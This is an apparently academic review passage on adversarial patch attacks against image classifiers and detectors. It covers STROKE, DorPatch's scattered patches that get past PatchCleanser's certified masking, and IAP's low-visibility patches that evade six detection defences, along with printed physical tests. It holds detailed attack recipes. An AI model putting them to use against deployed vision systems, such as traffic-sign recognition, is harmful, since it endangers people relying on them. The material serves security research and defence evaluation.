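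When their attack could choose single pixels freely, it succeeded on every image with a budget of 128 pixels or more on Inception v3 and an ordinary ResNet-50, and with 224 pixels on a robust ResNet-50. With patches of 2 by 2 pixels it did less well, roughly matching GreedyFool, the strongest earlier attack with free pixels in their comparison. Patches of 4 by 4 were weaker on the first two models. A budget of 224 pixels allows only 14 such patches, so the attacker has far fewer places to choose from.

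Zhong and Liu found a much larger difference between free pixels and patches on the object detector YOLOv8. They adapted Sparse-PGD to patches by scoring patch positions instead of pixels. On COCO images, 1,600 free pixels cut mean average precision from 55.1% to 15.5%, while 100 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which cover at most the same area, cut it only to 40.1%. They attribute the difference to images with several objects, where dispersed pixels can reach more of the objects.

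### The same patch in different places

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) measures the effect of position alone by moving an unchanged patch around each image. Its dataset, PatchMap, records how ResNet-50 responds to ten existing patches at three sizes, placed at every second pixel across and down ImageNet photographs.

A 50-by-50-pixel patch designed to look like a plate to the model fooled it on 39% of images when placed at random. On 84% of images, the patch worked in at least one position. At 10 by 10 pixels, it still worked in at least one position on 69% of images. That smaller patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about 0.2%, not the 2% that Kimhi and colleagues report.

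These best-position figures should be interpreted carefully, because an attacker who can try thousands of positions has many chances to change the label. Some photographs lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a plain grey square might also change the label. Testing a grey square as a control would show how much of the effect comes from the patch's pattern.

Kimhi and colleagues also tried to predict a good position without gradients or queries to the attacked model. They outlined the object with a segmentation network and placed the patch to cover as much of it as possible. This raised the large plate patch's success on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, and on five classifiers it beat random placement by 3 to 7 percentage points. Most of the gap between a random position and the best one remained. The most damaging positions usually lay on the object, but much of the object was not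 especially vulnerable, so the object's location is only a rough guide to where to attack.

### Thin strokes without gradients

Black-box attackers can also make the search easier by choosing simple shapes. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), an attack published in October, covers small parts of the image with thin, rotated, single-colour rectangles, typically 24 pixels long and one or two wide.

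STROKE first adds strokes one at a time, trying 25 random candidates for each and keeping the best. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, it removes one stroke at a time and tries 25 replacements, accepting a replacement only if it improves the attack. Replacing strokes helps most when they can cover only a little of the image. With strokes 18 pixels long and two wide, it raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

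Gupta and colleagues compared STROKE on ResNet-50 with IMPACT, which evolves several irregular patches, and Patch-RS, the single-patch version of Sparse-RS. All three had up to 10,000 queries per image and a nominal coverage of 2%.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

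STROKE's clearest advantage over IMPACT is speed. It also has a higher success rate, but that may be partly because its 2% limit applies to the average over a batch of images, so individual images can exceed it.

The attack is also far from the sparsest, since it changes 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels, whereas Sparse-RS reduced ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 4.2% by changing 50. The shapes don't have to be thin, either. Squares of 6 by 6 pixels, which have the same area as the 18-by-2 strokes, still succeeded on 93.0% of images. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, ellipses did slightly better than strokes.

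Gupta and colleagues tested STROKE against only one patch defence, the certified defence PatchGuard. They combined it with BagNet-17, a classifier that processes small areas of the image separately. STROKE succeeded on 55.2% of images and needed 4,817 queries on average. They report no result for BagNet-17 without PatchGuard, so we can't tell how much protection PatchGuard added. PatchGuard's proof covers only a single patch of limited size, so STROKE's success with strokes scattered over the image does not contradict it.

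Gupta and colleagues did not test STROKE against a patch detector. Its strokes, like the lines in the contest entries, may be easier for LGS to find than isolated pixels.

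## DorPatch against PatchCleanser: a scattered patch that survives masking

PatchCleanser is a certified defence for image classifiers that, unlike patch detectors, doesn't rely on traces a patch leaves in an image. It masks every place where a patch could be and compares the classifier's predictions. Its guarantee holds whatever the patch looks like, as long as the patch fits inside one region of limited size. DorPatch falls outside this guarantee because it uses a patch made of many small pieces, which still works when a mask hides some of them.

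### Covering every possible position

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes a single square patch with any content, anywhere in the image. The defender knows an upper limit on the patch's size but not its location. The defence needs a set of occlusion masks in which at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it lies. Xiang and colleagues call this property R-covering, where R is the set of regions the patch could occupy.

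Trying a mask at every pixel would take tens of thousands of predictions, so PatchCleanser moves the mask in steps. For a patch p pixels wide and a step of s pixels, the mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. In a 224-by-224 image, a patch 39 pixels wide covers about 3% of the area. With six mask positions in each direction, the step is 31 pixels and the mask is 69 pixels wide. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 68, and the second starts at pixel 31. The first mask covers a patch starting at pixel 30, which ends at pixel 68, and the second covers a patch starting one pixel later.

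The default set has 36 masks, one for each position in a six-by-six grid. Each mask hides about 9.5% of the image, three times the area of the patch.

In the first round, PatchCleanser classifies the image 36 times, once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all the second-round predictions for one of these minority masks agree, PatchCleanser returns their label. If no minority mask passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

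### Why a single patch cannot win

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, PatchCleanser is guaranteed to return the correct label for every version of that image with a patch of the permitted size. With 36 masks, checking an image takes 666 predictions, 630 for pairs of different masks and 36 for pairs in which both masks are the same.

The proof rules out a wrong answer at each of the three points where the algorithm can return a label:

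1. **All first-round labels agree on a wrong label.** At least one mask hides the whole patch. What remains is the clean image with one mask on it, which the classifier labels correctly, so the labels can't all be wrong.
2. **A wrong minority label passes the second round.** One of the second masks hides the whole patch. That leaves the clean image with two masks on it, which also gets the correct label and breaks the agreement.
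3. **The majority label is wrong and PatchCleanser returns it by default.** The mask that hides the patch must then have given the correct label as a minority label. With the patch gone, all of its second-round predictions are correct too, so PatchCleanser would already have returned the correct label.

This argument holds however the attacker made the patch, so even an adaptive attack can't succeed within the stated limits. With a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence in their comparison. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, within one percentage point of the undefended model's.

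The remaining images may or may not be vulnerable. Many fail the check because two masks can hide whatever identifies the object. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) certified only 4.8% of German traffic sign images with a normally trained ResNet-50, because one mask in the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit. Training the network on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks raised this to 60.0%. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023), training on the masks that did the most harm raised the certified share of ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% for a patch covering 3% of the image. Such training extends the guarantee to more images, but the guarantee still covers only the same kinds of patch.

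### How DorPatch chooses its pieces

He and colleagues dropped the requirement that the patch lie in one region. DorPatch optimises both the mask m and the new pixel values d in the usual patch formula. To have a gradient to follow, it lets m take any value between 0 and 1 in the first stage. At a pixel where m is 0.3, for example, the patched image is a blend of 30% new colour and 70% original. The optimisation minimises

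attack loss + λ₁ × group term + λ₂ × density term + λ₃ × structural loss

DorPatch also limits the total difference between the patched image and the original, a restriction that most patch attacks don't have.

The group term makes the patch practical to cut out and stick on. DorPatch divides the image into blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, 1,024 of them in a 224-by-224 image, and includes or excludes each block as a whole. The group term takes the square root of the sum of the squared mask values in each block, then adds up the results. Minimising this total pushes the mask towards zero across entire blocks. DorPatch multiplies λ₁ by 1.2 while the attack works and divides it by 1.3 when the attack stops working, so the patch keeps shrinking towards the size the attack requires.

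At the end of the first stage, DorPatch scores each square's importance by adding up its mask values, then keeps the highest-scoring squares that fit the patch budget. A 3% budget has room for 30 squares. Unlike a single gradient, a high mask value means that the optimisation still used most of the new colour there after up to 5,000 steps.

The density term spreads the squares out. It is the standard deviation of the amount of patch across 64 equal regions of the image, so it is zero when every region contains the same amount.

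DorPatch prepares its patch for PatchCleanser's masks by randomly occluding parts of the image, which He and colleagues call image dropout. At every step, it makes 128 copies of the patched image, removes randomly placed squares from each, and adjusts the patch to work on all the copies together. The squares cover between 1.5% and 12% of the image. Removing one square per copy trains the patch to cause a wrong answer, and removing two trains it to pass the 666-prediction check as well.

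In an untargeted attack, different masks could produce different wrong labels, and the disagreement would trigger PatchCleanser's second round. To avoid this, DorPatch starts without a target, finds the wrong label that occurs most often under the random occlusions, and then trains towards that label.

The structural loss makes the changes look like ordinary image content. For each pixel, it multiplies the sum of the squared differences from the neighbouring pixels by the smallest of those differences. An isolated speck differs from all its neighbours, so both factors are large. A pixel on an edge resembles at least one neighbour, so the smallest difference is close to zero, and so is the product. DorPatch then divides the product by the variance of the original image around that pixel, which reduces the penalty for changes in textured areas.

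In the second stage, DorPatch sets m to one in the chosen squares and to zero elsewhere, and optimises only the colours.

The test against PatchCleanser is close to an adaptive attack, although the attacker officially knows nothing about the defence. The patch is trained on images with square regions masked out, so it is clearly meant for a defence that masks images this way.

### Results on ImageNet

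He et al. used the ResNet trained for the PatchCleanser paper and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack was 100%. They compared DorPatch with several older attacks. LaVAN (Karmon et al.) makes one compact patch, here at a random position. Bai et al. use a generative network to make a compact patch that blends into the picture. RP2, known for stickers on stop signs, first finds the vulnerable areas of the image and then optimises separate pieces there.

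All the patches in the table had a 3% budget, and PatchCleanser's masks were sized for a 3% patch. The last column counts images on which every two-mask prediction was the same wrong label.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, no defence | Robust accuracy, PatchCleanser | Wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 6.2% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| Bai et al.'s inconspicuous patch | 36.7% | 80.9% | 0.0% |
| RP2 | 0.0% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
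| DorPatch | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |

PatchCleanser undid most of the damage from the compact patches but recovered fewer than six percentage points of accuracy under DorPatch. With a 6% budget, DorPatch left robust accuracy at 1.2%, and PatchCleanser misclassified 80.9% of the patched images while certifying those predictions.

RP2 fooled the defended classifier on more than four images in ten, so He and colleagues understate its effect when they describe it as unable to evade PatchCleanser. With a 12% budget, RP2 reduced robust accuracy to 16.7%, compared with 76.2% for LaVAN. A scattered patch can therefore often make PatchCleanser return a wrong answer even without training for occlusion. But it rarely makes the predictions agree on that answer. Even at 12%, only 5.5% of RP2's images were both wrong and certified.

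Larger masks didn't stop DorPatch. When PatchCleanser was set up for patches covering up to 12% of the image, its robust accuracy against a DorPatch patch covering 3% was 11.2%. At that setting, each of the default 36 masks would be about 102 pixels wide and hide a fifth of the image, more than any single square DorPatch trained with.

DorPatch depends heavily on knowing the attacked model. Patches that He and colleagues made on a DenseNet-121 with a 6% budget had a 45.3% success rate on a ResNet-50.

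### Random occlusion makes the difference

To find out why DorPatch works, He and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, keeping the budget at 3%. Without random occlusion, robust accuracy with PatchCleanser went back up to 86.7%, and PatchCleanser did not certify a wrong label for any patched image. Without the density term, robust accuracy was 9.0%, slightly lower than with the full method.

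The density term helped the attack get wrong predictions certified, especially against larger masks. At the 12% setting, removing it reduced the share of images that were both misclassified and certified from 38.1% to 26.9%. An evenly spread patch loses about the same number of pieces wherever the mask falls, which probably helps the predictions agree.

Random occlusion itself forces the patch to spread out, because a square landing on a compact patch would hide it completely. Removing the density term therefore doesn't make the patch compact. Scattering seems to be necessary against PatchCleanser, but the pieces must also work without each other.

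DorPatch without random occlusion is still scattered, yet it left robust accuracy at 86.7%, far above the 56.4% left by RP2. This may be because DorPatch limits the total change and keeps removing squares the attack doesn't need, so the remaining squares are barely enough and the attack fails when a mask hides some of them. RP2 doesn't limit how much its pixels change, so the pieces left unmasked may be strong enough more often.

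### Against Local Gradients Smoothing and digital watermarking

He and colleagues also tested DorPatch against LGS, which suppresses sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and Hayes's digital watermarking defence, which covers dense clusters in the saliency map. DorPatch was not designed to defeat either defence. These tests used a DenseNet classifier and a 3% budget.

| Attack | No defence | LGS | Digital watermarking |
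|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 96.0% | 90.9% |
| LaVAN | 7.4% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| DorPatch | 3.1% | 35.9% | 19.6% |

Both defended models were more accurate with a LaVAN patch than with no patch. In digital watermarking, the patch probably draws the occlusion mask away from the object, as Chiang and colleagues found on small images. In LGS, a very sharp patch makes ordinary edges look mild by comparison, so the defence suppresses fewer of them.

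Against LGS, smoothness contributed more than scattering. When He and colleagues removed the structural loss, robust accuracy under DorPatch rose from 35.9% to 75.5%, compared with 99.8% under LaVAN. The structural loss therefore accounts for about 40 points of the difference between the two attacks, and the rest of the method for about 24. However, the structural loss also pushes the patch toward textured areas, where LGS is most active. He and colleagues suggest that choosing less textured areas would weaken LGS further but would make the patch look somewhat worse.

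The DorPatch paper includes no such ablation for digital watermarking. It credits the patch's success against that defence to its ability to survive partial removal, but Hayes, who proposed the defence, had already beaten it by scattering pixels at random, without any training for occlusion. Scattering alone may therefore explain much of the 19.6%.

### The printed test

For a physical test, He and colleagues printed two ImageNet photographs of street signs and pasted them on a wall. They made a patch for each with a budget of 12%, varying the brightness, colour, angle and sharpness of the image during training to imitate printing and filming. They printed the patches, cut out the pieces and stuck them onto the photographs. Then they filmed the photographs with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, at angles of up to 30 degrees and in different lighting, and classified 1,000 frames for each test.

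The classifier was right on every frame without a patch and on none with DorPatch. PatchCleanser raised accuracy against DorPatch to between 1.4% and 2.4%, depending on mask size. Bai et al.'s inconspicuous patch reduced accuracy to 16.0% without a defence, but PatchCleanser raised it to 91.4% with the smallest masks.

The pieces looked like green stains around the edge of the sign. Setting up the attack took about 30 minutes, most of it spent cutting, compared with 5 minutes for the single patch.

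This small test shows that a scattered patch can survive being printed and captured by a camera, but the thousand frames come from only two flat photographs. The patch budget was also four times the 3% used in the main comparison. A real sign seen from a moving car would be a much harder target.

### The theorem still holds

PatchCleanser's theorem assumes that one mask hides the whole patch. DorPatch spreads 30 squares over the image, and no single mask can cover them all, so the attack falls outside the theorem and does not refute it. Part of the patch remains visible under each of the 36 masks. All 36 predictions can then be wrong, and if they agree, PatchCleanser returns the wrong label in the first round.

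The phrase "wrong and certified" can mislead because the two groups certify images differently. Xiang and colleagues certify only clean images with known labels, because their check compares each prediction with the true label. They use the result to estimate how well the defence will work in general, and say they don't aim to guarantee its answer on an individual image of unknown origin. He and colleagues leave out the true label and check only whether the predictions agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the predicted label is right, although a user could easily assume it does.

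In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that if a clean image passes the check, no patch that fits in one region can change the image's label and still pass. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the masked predictions disagree. The zeros for the two compact patches in the ImageNet table are consistent with this result. When a patched image passes with a wrong label, either the patch doesn't fit in one region or the clean image would have failed the check.

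Under DorPatch, agreement between the predictions on masked copies of an image is weak evidence that the image is clean. For a 3% patch, PatchCleanser with a ResNet certifies 50.0% of clean ImageNet images, or about 61% of those that an undefended ResNet classifies correctly. Images with DorPatch patches passed the check with a wrong label 49.8% of the time.

### Adding more occlusion masks

PatchCleanser can respond to an attacker with K separate patches by replacing each single mask with a combination of K masks, so that at least one combination hides all the patches. The proof then works as before, but the clean image must get the correct label under every combination of 2K masks.

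He and colleagues worked out the cost for 36 mask positions:

| Masks used at once | First-round predictions | Predictions over two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 630 |
| 2 | 630 | about 198,000 |
| 3 | 7,140 | about 25.5 million |

The numbers in the last column are higher than necessary because many pairs of combinations hide the same parts of the image. For example, two pairs of masks contain at most four different masks, and there are only about 67,000 different sets of one to four masks. Testing each set once would still take about 100 times the 666 predictions needed for a single patch.

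Because of this cost, He and colleagues tested two masks in the first round only. Robust accuracy rose from 10.2% to 16.3% at a 3% budget, with masks for 3% patches, and from 1.2% to 3.1% at a 6% budget. A small gain is to be expected, because two masks can hide only a few of the 30 pieces and DorPatch can train with two squares missing. The full two-round defence with two masks has not been tested against DorPatch.

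Two masks are a reasonable defence against an attacker who has only two patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one square of 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that two newer certified defences, PatchCURE and VOT, could not certify any images against two larger patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

Certifying an image against a patch of 30 pieces would require a correct label under every combination of 60 masks. PatchCleanser's 36 masks together cover the whole image, so the classifier would have to recognise a completely black picture. Smaller masks would hide less, but more of them would be needed to cover the image. With one mask for each of DorPatch's 1,024 squares, there would be more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30.

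Retraining the classifier looks more promising. He and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers without PatchCleanser. At a 3% budget, robust accuracy was 0.6% for a normally trained network and 57.3% for one trained on images with small changes to every pixel. At a 12% budget, the second network's robust accuracy fell to 13.0%. Training on DorPatch's own images might help more, but they thought it would take a lot of computation and did not try it.

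### CertMask and other recent certified defences

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. Its masks overlap so that at least k of them cover any possible patch, with k set to 6 in the main tests. If all the predictions agree, CertMask returns their label. Otherwise it returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer and a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

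Like PatchCleanser, CertMask assumes that the patch is one solid rectangle of known size. Its guarantee extends to several patches only if they are close enough together for one mask to cover them all. DorPatch falls outside this guarantee, and Lyu and colleagues did not test CertMask against it.

CertMask's guarantee is also less secure than PatchCleanser's within that limit. Lyu and colleagues prove that enough masks hide every patch, but their theorems don't show that the voting rule then picks the right label. Suppose k is 6 and the classifier labels a patched image correctly under eight masks, as "fox" under six and as "cat" under all the others. The rule would return "fox". PatchCleanser uses its second round to settle such disagreements.

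CertMask's 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports. That defence only has to raise an alarm, and it needs correct predictions under single masks rather than pairs of masks. CertMask's higher score may therefore reflect an easier condition rather than a stronger defence.

Whether CertMask is faster than PatchCleanser also depends on the settings. The number of predictions CertMask makes grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But by CertMask's formula, the 2% test needs 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions when the first-round predictions agree and at most 666 when they don't.

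Other certified defences relax different parts of the problem. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) does not require the patch's size, but it assumes one continuous region covering at most a quarter of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees an alarm instead of a correct label, and only for a single square patch. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends PatchCleanser to photographs with several labels and offers a tighter guarantee when the attacker has only one patch.

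MRCert, from October 2026, can certify some images that already contain a patch, which PatchCleanser's check cannot do. It returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier got wrong because of a 16-by-16-pixel patch. It also assumes that the patch is one continuous square. Zhou and colleagues outline an extension to any number of patches but leave its proof and implementation to future work.

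## IAP: a low-visibility patch against six defences

DorPatch gets past defences with many small pieces, while IAP does so with a single solid square of 84 by 84 pixels, which covers 14% of a 224-by-224 image. The IAP patch is neither pixel-sparse nor distributed, so its success must have another cause. Dutta and Zhang make a new patch for each image, using full knowledge of the classifier, and try to make the classifier output one chosen label.

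### Where the patch goes

IAP first looks for a place where changes would affect the classifier strongly but people would hardly notice them. It slides a window the size of the patch over the image and gives each position a score:

score = sum over the window of (importance / sensitivity)

The importance of each pixel comes from a Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct label. Sensitivity estimates how easily a person would notice a change at that pixel:

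sensitivity = 1 / (σ + λ), where σ = √min(σ_across, σ_down)

Here σ_across and σ_down measure how much neighbouring pixels vary horizontally and vertically, and λ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Taking the smaller of the two protects straight edges. A pole against the sky varies strongly from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so IAP treats its edge as sensitive. Gravel varies in both directions, so it can hide larger changes.

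The best place is often a compromise between high importance and high σ + λ. A pixel on a smooth face with an importance of 0.9 and a σ + λ of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while a pixel in nearby fur with an importance of 0.3 and a σ + λ of 0.5 adds 0.15.

### Changing the brightness but keeping the colour

The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels already there. IAP then changes it step by step to minimise

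w₁ × loss for the target label − w₂ × loss for the correct label + w₃ × D

The first two terms push the classifier towards the target label and away from the correct one. The third, D, is the perceptual penalty. It multiplies the change at each pixel by that pixel's sensitivity and averages the results over the patch, so a change to a smooth area raises the penalty more than an equal change to a textured one.

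IAP also restricts how a pixel can change. It averages the gradient over the three colour channels to get one number, g, and updates each channel by the rule

new value = old value × (1 − η × g × (σ + λ))

where η sets the step size. All three channels are multiplied by the same factor. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 50 might become 220, 110 and 55, which is a brighter version of the same colour. Dutta and Zhang describe this as changing every channel by the same amount, but their formula changes them by the same proportion. One consequence is that a completely black pixel can never change. The factor σ + λ also makes the steps larger in textured areas.

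The process stops when the classifier gives the target label a confidence of 0.9, or after 1,000 steps. On the transformer Swin Base, it took 379 steps and about 19 seconds per image on average.

Most of the low visibility comes from the update rule. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimiser that changes each colour channel separately, success on Swin Base rose from 99.4% to 100%, but the patch became plainly visible. Its LPIPS score, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look, rose from 0.07 to 0.66. The penalty made almost no difference in a separate test, where raising its weight from 0 to 7 lowered LPIPS only from 0.111 to 0.108.

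### What people noticed

For the human study, Dutta and Zhang recruited 28 people with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom already knew about adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs of images, each pair showing an attacked image next to the clean original. Half the attacked images came from IAP and half from MPGD, which takes ordinary gradient steps inside the square and changes no value by more than 16 out of 255. For each pair, people could choose the left image, the right image, "both look clean" or "both look adversarial". They identified the attacked image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the MPGD pairs.

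Showing the original alongside makes this a demanding test, since viewers normally have nothing to compare an image with. But the obvious noise in the MPGD images may have led people to look for noise and miss anything subtler.

An earlier attack with the same initials, which He and colleagues compared with DorPatch, was much easier to notice. In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) kept this patch to less than 2% of the image and did not aim for a particular wrong label. People who saw single images flagged 37.0% of those with this patch, compared with 12.2% of untouched photographs and 93.6% of images with Brown and colleagues' patch. The questions differed between the two studies, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

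### How Jujutsu and DiffPAD find a patch

Dutta and Zhang tested IAP against six defences. Jedi looks for high entropy, SAC uses a trained network to outline patches, and digital watermarking covers dense clusters in the saliency map. DIFFender and DiffPAD use diffusion models, which generate or repair images by removing noise step by step. Jujutsu combines a saliency map with a second check.

The second check is needed because, as Sharma and colleagues note, the real object can also be bright in the map. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021), in *Jujutsu*, therefore test whether the bright region still controls the label in a different photograph:

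1. Jujutsu averages the saliency map over small neighbourhoods, which favours dense clusters, and draws a box around the brightest point. The box covers about 20% of the image.
2. It copies the contents of the box into the least salient part of two clean photographs.
3. If both photographs now get the same label as the original image, it treats the box as a patch.
4. A generative network fills in the box, and the classifier labels the repaired image. If the label stays the same, Jujutsu treats the alarm as false.

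On ImageNet, this detected between 93.4% and 99.7% of the patches that covered 5% to 7% of the image. Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that lowers the patch's saliency, which succeeded 4.9% of the time on average, compared with 99% for ordinary patches on undefended models. But they assume the attacker wants a universal patch, one that works on any photograph. An attacker who makes a new patch for every image doesn't need the patch to survive step 2.

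*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for areas that a diffusion model changes when it restores the image. It first shrinks the image, which disrupts the fine pattern of a patch, and has the model restore it to full size. It then subtracts the result from the input and counts the pixels with large differences to estimate the patch's area. Finally, it slides a square window of that area over the image and repaints the place where the window contains the most changed pixels.

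The threshold for a "large" difference rises with the average difference over the whole image. Fu and colleagues support this with a theorem about the restoration error:

error ≤ 2 × ε × area of the patch + terms that do not depend on the patch

where ε limits the size of the patch's changes. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a strong patch leaves a large error. It does suggest how a faint patch could escape, because a small ε can offset a large area. They chose the threshold using highly visible patches that covered 3%, 5% or 7% of the image.

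### Success after six defences

Dutta and Zhang made patches using an undefended ResNet-50, with "toaster" as the target class, then passed the patched images through each defence. The table shows how often the classifier still labelled the images "toaster". GDPA uses a generative network to make a patch for each image and partly blends it into the picture.

| Defence | IAP | MPGD | GDPA | LaVAN | Brown and colleagues' patch |
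|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Jujutsu | 99.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| DIFFender | 99.8% | 95.7% | 57.0% | 53.2% | 35.5% |
| DiffPAD | 98.6% | 92.1% | 52.1% | 39.8% | 33.2% |
| Digital watermarking | 89.8% | 79.0% | 1.3% | 54.0% | 1.4% |
| Jedi | 78.6% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 46.8% |

IAP had the highest success rate against every defence, although it was not designed to evade any of them. Its success rate was 100% against SAC, slightly higher than its 99.5% on the undefended ResNet-50. The defence test may therefore have included only patches that had already fooled the undefended model, which would slightly raise all the success rates in that test.

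The large patches also tested the defences harder than their designers had. In Fu and colleagues' test, DiffPAD raised the accuracy of the classifier ConvNeXt under Brown and colleagues' patch from 4.7% to 82.3%, close to its 83.9% on clean images without a defence. Here the same kind of patch still produced the target label in a third of cases after DiffPAD. The two tests also used different classifiers, so patch size may not be the only reason DiffPAD did worse here.

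Jedi resisted IAP best, possibly in part because the placement score favours textured areas, which tend to have high entropy. Jedi could then repaint part of the patch simply because the background is busy.

### How much comes from small changes alone

MPGD has no perceptual penalty and doesn't try to preserve a pixel's colour, yet it beat the two highly visible patches, Brown and colleagues' patch and LaVAN, against all six defences. Against DIFFender and DiffPAD, it came within seven percentage points of IAP. Limiting the size of the changes therefore seems enough to defeat these two defences in most cases.

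SAC is the exception, stopping nearly nine in ten MPGD patches but no IAP patches. This may be because SAC's network learned to recognise coloured noise, which MPGD produces and IAP's update rule suppresses. People also found MPGD patches easy to spot and IAP patches hard to spot.

However, IAP also changes the image less overall than MPGD does, even though it sets no per-pixel limit. On ResNet-50, its squared error relative to the brightness of the patched area was roughly half of MPGD's. Running MPGD with a lower limit, such as 8/255, would help show whether SAC misses IAP because the colours stay the same or because the changes are smaller.

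Dutta and Zhang argue that a targeted patch needs unlimited changes. Their results without a defence support this for only one of the four ImageNet classifiers, Swin Base, where MPGD succeeded on 70.5% of images and IAP on 99.4%. On the other three, including ResNet-50, MPGD succeeded on between 96.5% and 98.8% of images.

Jujutsu's failure probably has little to do with visibility. GDPA's patches are much easier to see than IAP's, but they got past Jujutsu in 94.0% of cases. Like IAP, GDPA fits its patch to one image, so the pattern may stop working when Jujutsu copies it into another. The strong patterns of Brown and colleagues and of LaVAN apparently keep working after they are copied, which allows Jujutsu to detect them.

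### Does the patch attract the classifier's attention?

Dutta and Zhang tested whether the patch stands out in Grad-CAM heatmaps of the attacked images by checking whether each heatmap's highest point lay inside the patch. The highest point lay outside the patch in 70.1% of cases, averaged over four classifiers. The figure was 81.3% for Swin Base but only 53.7% for ResNet-50, the classifier used in the defence test.

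The patch contained the highest point of the saliency map in almost half of the ResNet-50 images. Jujutsu uses a different saliency method, but if its map looks similar, its box must often have landed on the patch. This also suggests that IAP evaded Jujutsu at the copying step.

The 70.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same square contained the highest point before the attack. The patch covers 14% of the image, so a random point would lie outside it about 86% of the time. IAP places the patch in areas that matter to the classifier, so the highest point should fall inside it more often than chance. The check also uses only the highest point of the heatmap, while digital watermarking looks for whole clusters.

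A patch can also be easy to see and still have low saliency. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, trained visible 64-by-64 patches with an extra penalty on the Grad-CAM heatmap inside the patch. On VGG19, the patch's share of the total heatmap fell from 76.3% to 6.8%, slightly less than the 8.2% of the image it covered. Targeted success dropped from 99.98% to 77.88%. When any wrong label counted as success, the share fell from 50.9% to 2.6%, and the attack remained as strong as before. A patch therefore doesn't need low visibility to defeat a defence that relies on Grad-CAM.

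### Smaller patches, printed patches and unknown classifiers

IAP becomes less effective and more visible when it changes fewer pixels. On Swin Base, reducing the patch from 14% of the image to 4% lowered its success rate from 99.4% to 90.7%, and at 2% it was 72.2%. LPIPS within the patch rose from 0.07 at 14% to 0.41 at 2%, about twice the 0.20 of the full-sized MPGD patches on the same classifier, because a smaller patch has to change each pixel more. The success rates against the six defences may therefore not hold for a small IAP patch.

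The choice of "toaster" as the target label probably matters less. Without a defence, the attack had success rates of 99.3% and 99.6% on ResNet-50 with two other labels. Dutta and Zhang did not repeat the defence test with other targets or classifiers.

Printed IAP patches fooled a classifier 70% of the time on average. The test used five photographs of each of five objects, taken from different viewpoints, and counted any wrong label as a success. But the printed patches started from a picture of a sticker, whereas the digital ones start from the scene's own pixels. The result therefore shows that the method can produce a working sticker, but not that an invisible patch survives printing. The printed patches were also not tested against any of the six defences. For comparison, Bai and colleagues' printed patches fooled their classifier in 60 of 162 photographs of street signs.

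IAP can also attack a classifier whose parameters are unknown. The attacker uses a known ResNet-50 to position and initialise the patch, then refines it with at most 12,000 queries to the target. On five classifiers, this method produced a wrong label for 89% to 97% of images. The patches were more visible than those from the ordinary attack on ResNet-50, with LPIPS scores between 0.22 and 0.27 compared with 0.12.

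### Would retraining the defences help?

Dutta and Zhang did not retrain any defence on IAP's patches. Retraining SAC on them is an obvious next step, since Liu and colleagues had already suggested training it on faint patches.

Retraining a defence may not help it find patches unlike those it was retrained on. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) tests retrained versions of SAC and PatchZero in the driving simulator CARLA. The patches used for retraining were optimised to work under varying conditions and covered 25% of the box around a vehicle. In the examples shown, both defences removed noisy patches completely but missed AdvCaT, a mosaic that resembles the surroundings.

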